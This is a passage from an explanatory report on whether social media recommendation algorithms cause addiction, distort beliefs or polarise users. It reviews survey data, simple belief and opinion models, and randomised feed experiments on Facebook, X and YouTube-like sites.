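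### Withdrawal, tolerance and abstinence

In drug addiction, tolerance means a person needs more of the drug to get the same effect, and withdrawal means they feel ill or distressed without it. The Bergen questions measure these only loosely. Ana might feel an urge to watch more and more prank clips because the clips have improved. A teenager who becomes restless when a parent takes the phone away may be missing friends, or may resent the parent.

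Ciudad-Fernández and his co-authors tested whether all six components indicate a problem. They gave the Bergen scale and a similar questionnaire to 2,761 adolescents in Spain, along with measures of mental health. Answers about salience and tolerance clustered together, as did answers about the other four components. Adolescents with higher scores on those four were more depressed, anxious and lonely, while those with higher scores on salience and tolerance were less depressed and had higher self-esteem. Adding all six into one total therefore mixes signs of enthusiasm with signs of distress. The study surveyed the adolescents only once, so it can't show that enthusiasm protects mental health.

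Xie and her co-authors found tolerance in 90% of their patients and 33% of the regular users, so it is common among patients but not specific to them. Withdrawal separated the groups better. It was reported in 91% of patients and 17% of regular users. Both figures come from interviews with the adolescents and their families, not from observing anyone who had stopped.

Abstinence experiments are a more direct test, and the two described earlier found little sign of severe withdrawal. The Americans whom Allcott and his co-authors paid to cut their use reported slightly better wellbeing, and they didn't quickly return to their old level when the payments stopped. On Douyin, four weeks away from the app made no significant difference to later use. However, people could feel miserable for the first few days without it showing in an average over several weeks. Neither experiment focused on people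 with a clinical problem, who are the most likely to suffer withdrawal. Feeling better after a break also doesn't rule out addiction, since people who give up smoking may eventually feel better too.

### The dispute over the name

One argument for speaking of addiction is that the three ICD-11 features of gaming disorder do not depend on the activity being a game, so a person who shows the same features with social media would seem to deserve the same diagnosis. Xie's patients spent about 50 hours a week on social media, and psychiatrists rated 53 of them as markedly or severely ill. The team had excluded anyone with another current psychiatric disorder, such as major depression, which counts against the view that compulsive use is always a symptom of something else. The patients' scores for impulsivity and depression were also almost identical to those of 81 patients with gaming disorder,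 but this is weaker evidence because the psychiatrists had used the gaming criteria to select Xie's patients.

There is also a practical argument for recognising social media addiction as a disorder, which is that clinicians would have criteria for deciding whom to screen and treat. Esther Rincón, a psychologist at San Pablo CEU University in Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that clinicians see very serious cases, including children who fail at school, but have no criteria for diagnosing them.

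Critics reply that the usual research method makes such addictions too easy to find. Researchers take the criteria for drug addiction, substitute another activity, and count the people who say the criteria apply to them. The Bergen scale began as a scale for Facebook addiction, and its developers then replaced "Facebook" with "social media". Ciudad-Fernández and his co-authors argue that this approach does not distinguish intense but healthy involvement from illness. Keen amateurs could look like addicts if they were asked the same questions about their hobby or sport.

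Another objection is that the proposed disorder is not tied to a specific behaviour. In November 2026 an expert commission of the journal *The Lancet Psychiatry* called for action on problematic internet use, which it said may affect more than 10% of the world's population. Healthcare in Europe's *Problematic internet use* (2026) reports that the commission uses the term for everything from gaming and shopping to obsessive searches about one's health. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, objects in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet...* (2026) that the internet is an environment and not a behaviour. He compares the concept to "problematic use of the urban environment". He also thinks the commission left out sceptical researchers and took the addiction model for granted. Social media use is a narrower category, but it still covers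 chatting with friends, posting, and watching strangers' videos, and a person might lose control over only one of these.

The two camps disagree less about severe cases than about everyone else. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who thinks that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious impairment, and the wrong one for the vast majority. The evidence fits her position best. Xie's patients show that severe cases exist, and Anderson and Wood's survey suggests that they are a small minority, at least among adults. Anderson and Wood's experiment is a good reason not to tell ordinary users that they are addicted, but a much weaker reason to withhold a diagnosis from someone like Sam, whose control is already impaired.

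Nesi adds that a narrow definition makes it easier to hold platforms responsible, because calling every user an addict shifts attention from the product's design to the individual's psychology. This matters in practice now that juries have found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to young users, as *Engineered Addiction* (Kuntz, 2026) reports.

### What would show that the algorithm is the cause?

A person can be addicted to social media without a recommender having caused it. Gaming disorder can develop offline, and gambling is much older than the internet. Xie's definition of social media included the messaging service WeChat as well as Douyin, so some of the patients may have been addicted to messaging. The *Lancet Psychiatry* commission lists personalised recommendations among the features that can encourage excessive use, together with infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Researchers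 who study a whole app can't separate the effects of these features.

To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a personalised or non-personalised feed on the same app, with the other features unchanged. Participants should not have the disorder at the start, and the study should last at least a year to match the diagnostic criteria. Clinicians who did not know which feed each person had received would then make the diagnoses. Ideally, a third group would get an equally appealing feed made by human editors. Otherwise, the personalised feed might cause more addiction only because its videos were better, as any other source of good videos would.

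Such a trial would have to be large because the disorder is probably rare. If 2% of people developed it with the ordinary feed and 3% with the personalised one, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to meet this standard. The studies by Xiao and by Xie and the experiment by Anderson and Wood did not vary the algorithm. Kalra varied it for millions of users in India, but only for a month, and she measured behaviour on the platform instead of diagnosing anyone. The trial with 700 TikTok users comes closest in design because it switches off personalisation for one group and measures problematic use, but the change lasts only two weeks.

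Researchers could run a smaller trial with people who already meet the criteria, turning off personalisation for a random half. If that half recovered more often, the algorithm would be helping to sustain the disorder, whatever started it.

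## How can repeated exposure change what a user believes?

Selection neglect led Ana to believe, wrongly, that nearly everyone shares her opinion. A short calculation shows how large that error can become, even if every article in her feed is accurate.

### Selection neglect in numbers

Suppose Ana's town is debating whether to close its centre to cars, and exactly half of the residents are in favour. Ana doesn't know this. Her belief about the share in favour is a Beta(5,5) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. It works as if she had already heard from ten residents, five on each side, so her best estimate is 50%.

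Her feed then shows her 20 posts about the plan, 16 in favour and 4 against. If she treats them as a random sample of residents, she adds them to her counts. Her belief becomes Beta(21,9), and her estimate rises to 21/30, or 70%.

If Ana knew that the recommender was four times as likely to show a post in favour as a post against, she would expect an evenly divided town to produce a feed of about 16 posts in favour and 4 against. She would then have no reason to move far from 50% after seeing those posts.

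Her clicks can make the next feed more lopsided. Suppose her chance of clicking on a post is proportional to how popular she thinks its side is. After the first feed, her clicks split in the ratio 16 × 0.7 to 4 × 0.3, so about 90% go to posts in favour. If the recommender matches the next feed to her clicks, it shows 18 posts in favour. The table shows two rounds after the first feed, rounded to whole posts.

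| Feed | Posts in favour, out of 20 | Ana's belief afterwards | Her estimate | Her estimate if every feed had 16 in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | Beta(21,9) | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 18 | Beta(39,11) | 78% | 74% |
| 3 | 19 | Beta(58,12) | 83% | 76% |

Most of the error after three feeds comes from selection neglect, since an unchanging feed would have taken Ana to 76%. The loop matters more in the long run, because a feed that follows her clicks can take her estimate close to 100%, while an unchanging feed can never take it past 80%. She also becomes more certain, as the standard deviation of her belief shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 5.

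So far Ana has only misjudged what other people think. Her own view of the plan changes only if she takes its apparent popularity as a reason to support it. *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations* (2024) mentions that how common a trait seems in a network may affect people's own beliefs and behaviour, but this extra step needs its own evidence.

### Do people notice what is missing?

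In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people correct for selection in the evidence they see when they know exactly how it was selected. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added others only if that side had fewer than three.

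Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and including them lowers the estimate to 110.

All the participants had passed a quiz on the rules, yet many of them averaged only the numbers they could see. Among those who used a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. An on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half. Enke concludes that participants often didn't think of the hidden numbers.

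This is strong evidence that selection neglect exists, but the task was abstract. Users of a real feed don't know the selection rule, which makes it harder to correct for, but they also get information from outside the feed when they talk to neighbours and see election results.

To test something closer to a real feed, Jason Burton, Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen built a miniature social media platform. Nearly 500 people first reacted to short posts arguing about political and social topics. About 1,000 others then reported their beliefs before and after reading feeds that different algorithms had compiled from those posts. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), readers found the high-engagement posts interesting and insightful, but these posts tended to make their beliefs more polarised and less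 accurate. The effects varied considerably by topic.

The experiment shows directly that selection can change beliefs, at least briefly. It doesn't show that selection neglect caused the change, because the arguments in the posts may have persuaded people on their own.

People can also do the selecting, without an algorithm. In the theoretical model of *Learning from Shared News*, people share news selectively and their friends fail to allow for this. That is enough to polarise beliefs even when all the news is true and unbiased. News aggregators can reduce the polarisation in this model.

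### Repetition and followed accounts

Readers can also make mistakes by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose the 16 posts in favour of Ana's plan all repeat four original reports, while the 4 posts against it are independent. Counting each report once would give her a belief of Beta(9,9) and leave her estimate at 50%. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found experimentally that many people fail to make this correction. A recommender that promotes popular stories could plausibly worsen this error by showing many versions of the same story, but the experiment did not involve a recommender.

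A feed can also influence later beliefs by changing whom a user follows. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Nature Asia reports that the algorithmic feed made people more likely to follow conservative political activists, but switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on whom they followed. Gizmodo's *Researchers Find That X's Algorithm Can Push Users to Lean More Conservative* reports no significant difference in following liberal accounts or news outlets.

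This route has better evidence for its first step than the other routes do, because the researchers randomised real feeds. A user who follows an activist will keep seeing that activist's posts after turning the algorithm off. It is harder to isolate the lasting effect of those later posts on users' beliefs, because the users had also seen other content in the algorithmic feed.

Some audits measure an algorithm's influence by comparing its feed with a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that past recommendations may have influenced whom their participants followed. If so, the comparison could underestimate the algorithm's total influence.

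### A model of opinion and recommendation

Researchers in physics, computer science and the social sciences use mathematical models to study how opinions change through interaction. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, review this field. Many of the models place each opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, and one of the basic mechanisms is assimilation, in which people move towards the opinions they encounter. A simple model of one user and one recommender combines assimilation with a pull back towards the user's original opinion:

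x_{t+1} = x_t + f (y_t − x_t) + b (x_0 − x_t)

y_t = k x_t

Here x_t is the user's opinion after t feeds, x_0 is the original opinion, and y_t is the average position of the posts in the feed. The parameter f is the strength of the feed's pull, and b is the strength of the pull back towards the original opinion from everything that sustains it, such as family and friends. Both are small positive numbers. The parameter k represents the recommender's behaviour. If k is 1, the posts match the user's opinion exactly. If k is 1.5, they are one and a half times as far from the centre as the user's opinion, and if k is negative, they come from the other side of the centre.

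Substituting the second equation into the first gives the point where the opinion settles:

x* = x_0 / (1 − L), where L = f (k − 1) / b

This has the same form as the earlier formula for a positive feedback loop, with L as the loop strength. If f and b are both 0.1 and k is 1.5, L is 0.5 and the loop doubles the original opinion. Two people who start at 0.2 and −0.2 end up at 0.4 and −0.4. If b is only 0.04, L is 1.25, and their opinions keep diverging until they reach opposite ends of the scale.

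A feed that matches the user's views exactly has no effect in this model, because L is 0 when k is 1. Seeing more of the same therefore makes people more extreme only if there is another factor, such as posts that are slightly more extreme than the reader, or a reader who treats agreement as new evidence, as Ana did.

Posts from the other side can have opposite effects depending on how people react. With f and b at 0.1 and k at −0.5, a user who starts at 0.2 and assimilates what they read will settle at 0.08, close to the centre. But people may also move away from opinions they dislike, which Starnini and colleagues list as a separate mechanism, distancing. If the same posts push the user away with the same strength, L becomes f (1 − k) / b, or 1.5, and the opinion moves to the end of the scale.

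The model is only an illustration, and its parameters would differ between people and topics. It also keeps k fixed, whereas a recommender with an incentive to shift opinions might learn to vary k.

### How a ranking becomes more extreme than its readers

A recommender does not need a preference for extreme content to produce a k above 1. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, demonstrated another way it can happen, using lists of ten news articles with political labels from "left" to "right". In their model, the probability that a reader clicks on article n is proportional to:

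β^(10 − r_n) × C

The rank r_n is article n's position in the list, β measures the advantage of a higher position, and C is the tendency of readers with a given political stance to choose articles with n's label. Each click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η. The parameter λ controls personalisation: when it is 0, everyone sees the same ranking, and when it is 1, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each get a ranking based only on their own group's behaviour.

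The researchers first measured how 432 Americans used lists of articles shown in random order. Each step up the list raised the chance of a click by about 9%, so the top article had roughly twice the chance of the bottom one. People also preferred articles that matched their own stance. Those with the strongest views were the most active, liking or sharing about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

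A ranking that rewards likes and shares gives the most extreme readers extra influence over which articles appear near the top. With personalisation, readers on the other side don't offset that influence. Moderate readers on the same side then see more extreme articles near the top and click on them more often.

In a second experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed in response to their behaviour. Some saw a shared ranking based only on clicks (λ = 0, η = 0), and others saw a personalised one with a large reward for likes and shares (λ = 1, η = 100). With the personalised ranking, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side increased by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. Extreme-right articles had an average position of 7.7 in the shared ranking and 3.2 in the ranking for right-leaning readers. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly.

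The size of the effect may not carry over to real platforms. One like was worth a hundred extra clicks in this experiment, and the researchers introduced the reward and the personalisation together, so only their simulations separate the effects of the two. The experiment supports the claim that engagement leads to more extreme reading, but it does not show whether that reading changes beliefs, because D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on and not whether their opinions changed.

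### Do feeds show more of the same?

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the idea that personalisation surrounds people with content they already agree with. An echo chamber is a group in which people mostly hear from others who share their views, whether or not an algorithm is involved.

Simulations give some support to the idea that users' choices become narrower. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated purchases and listening using records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. At each step, a simulated user either took something from the recommender's list or chose independently, and the researchers regularly retrained the recommender on these choices. In some cases, users who relied more on recommendations had consumed a more varied range of items by the end of the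 simulation. But when the researchers held this reliance fixed and followed users over time, each user's choices became less varied with every recommender they tested.

It is hard to say how much of this decline the recommenders caused. Barlacchi and colleagues found that relying on recommendations mainly affected how varied consumption was at the start, not how that variety changed over time. When the simulated users chose without recommendations, they picked largely from popular items and their own past choices, which could narrow consumption by itself. A person can also listen to fewer artists without changing any beliefs.

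Audits of real feeds on X fit the filter-bubble account poorly. Epstein and colleagues found that the algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with users' values, and they suspect replies are the reason. Likes and reposts correlated with users' stated values (average correlations were between 0.22 and 0.41), but replies barely did (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, so this explanation depends on the heavy weight X gave them.

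The suspected loop between replies and recommendations is untested, and another explanation is possible. Posts with the most engagement across the platform tended to express values closer to Republicans' values, so a ranking based on overall popularity would suit Democrats badly even if they never replied to anything. Researchers could test the loop by removing replies from the ranking score for a random group of users.

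The size of the mismatch seems to depend on how researchers measure it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared engagement-ranked feeds with feeds ranked by the values users wanted to see. The average correlation between the two was 0.06, so on average the rankings were almost unrelated. For individual feeds, the correlation ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

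A post can conflict with a reader's values without conflicting with their politics. For example, a Democrat who cares about kindness may see another Democrat viciously insult Republicans in a post. A feed can therefore be full of posts that the reader objects to and still be politically one-sided.

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed for each participant using the 10 tweets the person most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the one Twitter's algorithm selected, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. In this case, the feed people asked for was closer to a filter bubble than the algorithm's. The result could change with a larger pool of tweets, which might include more civil posts from opponents.

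Epstein's team developed a browser extension to rank feeds by users' stated values. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), he similarly warns that it could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

X has changed its feed since these audits, the later of which used data from autumn 2024. Replies now carry less weight, and Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, claims that X has cut recommendations of "rage bait" by an order of magnitude, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026).

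### Anger at the other side

If feeds often show people things they object to, hostility may be a more relevant danger than a false sense of agreement. Milli and colleagues asked participants how each political tweet made them feel about their own side and the other side. Compared with tweets in the chronological feed, those the algorithm selected made people feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

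The algorithm also selected angrier tweets. It increased the anger readers perceived in each tweet's author by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and by 0.75 for political tweets. Readers of the political tweets felt angrier themselves, by 0.37 standard deviations. The researchers checked readers' judgements of the tweets against labels from the language model GPT-4 and found a similar pattern.

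Hostile posts by other authors and on other platforms also seem to attract engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found this association on Facebook and Twitter, but could not determine how much the platforms' algorithms contributed. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks received far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements.

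Attacks tend to get more engagement, which gives politicians a reason to write more of them. The additional attacks would then also appear in chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that their audit cannot detect this effect, because it compares two feeds drawn from existing posts. The association between attacks and engagement is well documented, but it does not prove that politicians attack more often because of it.

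The audit also measured readers' feelings about each side immediately after each tweet. Milli and colleagues therefore cannot tell from these data whether readers forget their annoyance by evening or grow a little more hostile each day. They note that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on affective polarisation.

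## Do ranking algorithms polarise their users?

If social media were the main cause of rising polarisation in the United States, polarisation should have grown fastest among the people who use it most. The opposite seems to have happened. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown more among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39. Their 2018 paper, *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, examined voting in elections from 1996 to 2016. Compared with previous elections, Republicans did at least as well in 2016 among the people who used the internet least as among those who used it more.

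These comparisons count against the idea that the internet simply polarises whoever uses it, but they don't rule out more complicated explanations. Cable television might have made older people more hostile while social media did the same to younger people. Politicians and journalists also use social media heavily, so what spreads there can reach people who never log in.

Most of the studies covered by *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* link heavy digital media use to higher polarisation, and the studies designed to identify causes largely agree. These causal studies conflict on the effect of seeing opposing views. Seeing them on Twitter increased polarisation in one experiment, but two months of news from the opposing side on Facebook reduced hostility in another.

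Many of these studies examine the internet or a whole platform rather than the ranking algorithm alone. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers have to change the feeds of randomly chosen users and keep everything else the same, which several teams have now done.

### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments with consenting users. The academics took no payment from Meta and had the final say on the analysis. Meta could not block publication.

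In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some participants a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. These participants spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, although on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. Over three months, the change did not significantly affect their political attitudes, issue polarisation or affective polarisation.

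*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo-chamber explanation. The researchers first measured how one-sided ordinary feeds were. The median American user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. But political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news made up 6.7%.

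The experiment included 23,377 users. From late September to late December 2020, the researchers moved all content from like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half of them. That content then made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources with no clear leaning rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%.

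After the election, the researchers measured eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and beliefs about election misconduct. None changed significantly, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 subgroup comparisons. Another experiment in the same project reduced reshared content, and the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that this did not change attitudes either.

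Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for their result. Politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and Facebook is a small part of what they read, watch and hear. Persuasion is also difficult, especially during a presidential campaign. In the opinion model described earlier, the feed's pull (f) may be weak compared with the pull of everything else in a person's life (b). If so, even a large change to the feed would hardly move opinions.

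The experiment also could not measure how years of earlier Facebook use had affected the participants. The researchers reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not increase it. Increasing it might polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and varied whether the recommendations were politically balanced or slanted. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions about policy. This makes it less likely that a one-sided list of videos can quickly change someone's mind, but it does not rule out an effect that builds up over months of viewing.

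### Emergency changes at Facebook

Facebook changed its ranking algorithm in the middle of the 2020 experiments. At the start of November, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures to push down untrustworthy news about the election. Chhandak Bagchi, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and his co-authors noticed the overlap and estimate that the measures cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to Courthouse News.

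The overlap is mainly a problem for the comparison between algorithmic and chronological feeds. The control group in that experiment used Facebook's standard algorithm, which was unusually cautious for part of the study. The chronological feed therefore looked worse for misinformation than it would have against the algorithm of a few months earlier. The null result on attitudes is also harder to interpret, because it comes partly from a comparison with this cautious version.

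The original paper acknowledged that the results might have differed if the researchers had replaced the algorithm with something other than a chronological feed. This only partly answers the criticism, because it concerns the treatment group's feed, whereas Bagchi and his co-authors object that the control group's feed changed.

The criticism applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources, because the emergency measures targeted untrustworthy news and the share of content from like-minded sources remained stable in the control group throughout.

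The chronological-feed experiment measured only what happened when participants who had already used an algorithmic feed, many of them for years, stopped using it. Its results are therefore too narrow to show that social media algorithms do not polarise people, though AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* reports that Meta and some headlines presented them as evidence of this.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

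Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching X's algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. The polling firm YouGov recruited active users in the United States, 76% of whom were using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

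The design amounts to two experiments. In the first, 1,206 people started with the chronological feed, and some switched the algorithm on while the rest left it off. In the second, 3,759 people started with the algorithmic feed, and some switched the algorithm off while the rest kept it.

Switching the algorithm on moved users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. They gave higher priority to issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, and were more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their views on the war in Ukraine also moved closer to the Kremlin's. Switching it off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though this comparison included three times as many people. Neither change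 affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

The raw percentages show the pattern:

| Share of participants who... | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| found the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

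After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on answered similarly to people who had used it all along, but those who had switched it off did not move back. The rise from 19.6% to 25.2% is modest but not trivial, since it means the feed changed how roughly one person in 18 answered the question about the Trump investigations.

### Followed accounts

The researchers think the accounts participants followed explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also contained about 20% more conservative posts, but only 3% more liberal ones.

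People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the experiment, those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably already followed the recommended accounts they liked. Switching it off stopped new recommendations, but people still followed those accounts. The same explanation could apply to the experiment by Guess and colleagues, who also switched off an algorithm that people had been using.

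This explanation fits the data well, but the researchers did not randomise which accounts people followed. Opinions may also persist whatever people read afterwards. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give people the algorithmic feed for a few weeks, return everyone to the chronological feed, and then, for a random half of the participants, remove the accounts they had followed during those weeks.

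People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from people who had kept the default setting. Those who had chosen it were, on average, slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and still found the asymmetry. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it.

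### How reliable is the X result?

In the final survey, 85.4% of respondents said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who ran the browser extension, 89.2% were on the correct setting. Because compliance was high, estimates that correct for non-compliance are very similar to the main results.

About 22% of the people who completed the first survey did not complete the last one. The rate was nearly the same for the chronological feed (21.9%) and the algorithmic feed (21.7%). People who had to change their setting dropped out slightly more often than people who did not (22.7% versus 20.9%). The researchers calculated how much selective dropout could have distorted the estimates and concluded that it does not explain the results.

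Four outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) considered the experiment rigorous. Their main reservations were about how far its results generalise. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in this setting happened to be conservative content, and that the same kind of ranking could move opinion to the left in another country. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, points out that X keeps changing its algorithm, and that the study does not show how the algorithm would affect people who are new to X or whether the effect grows or fades over the long term.

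Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. This fits Quattrociocchi's explanation of the conservative tilt, although it does not rule out that Musk also had an influence.

### Why opinions can shift without polarisation

Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' average opinions, so an algorithm can shift opinions without increasing polarisation. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative), the average Democrat is at 30 and the average Republican at 70. If an algorithm moves both groups 3 points to the right, the gap is still 40 points. If it moves only Republicans 3 points to the right, the gap grows to 43.

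The X experiment looks more like the second case. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed, so the experiment may have slightly increased issue polarisation. However, the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. The experiment found no effect on affective polarisation.

Hostility can also stay the same while opinions change. A Republican who sees more posts about immigration may come to see it as more urgent without liking Democrats any less. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions about current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to shift. People also probably had far more time to form an opinion of the other party than of a recent criminal investigation.

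### Removing or adding hostile posts

Feelings towards the other party can change within days if researchers target hostile content directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with a browser extension that reorders the X feed before the user sees it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as antidemocratic or hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

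The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. After three days with their normal feeds, they began a week of treatment. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of its participants, who then saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. A parallel experiment added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

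The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a 100-degree feeling thermometer. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who had seen more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

Warmth moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, which supports a causal effect, though each confidence interval comes close to zero. Oddly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as much effect as a 91% reduction. This could be chance, or the added posts may have been especially noticeable. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

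According to Piccardi and colleagues, the effects were about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation. This does not mean that a week of reranking reversed three years of change, since the researchers did not measure whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond the following day. Participants' anger and sadness changed in surveys shown within the feed but not in the final survey, so at least the emotional effects probably faded quickly.

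### Five rankers over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested reranking for longer and on more platforms. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, then tested three winning entries and two rankers of their own. The final sample was 9,386 people, whose browser extension applied either one of the five rankers or the normal ranking to Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025.

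The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the normal ranking. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Affective polarisation | User experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
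| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with surprising ones, such as a liberal sceptical of immigration | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
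| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combined feeling thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, but this change was not significant at the 5% level.

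A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean much more goodwill towards opponents. Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by about equal amounts, though neither change was significant separately. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but the earlier figure covers only warmth towards the other party. The longer experiment therefore probably reduced hostility by less than this comparison suggests.

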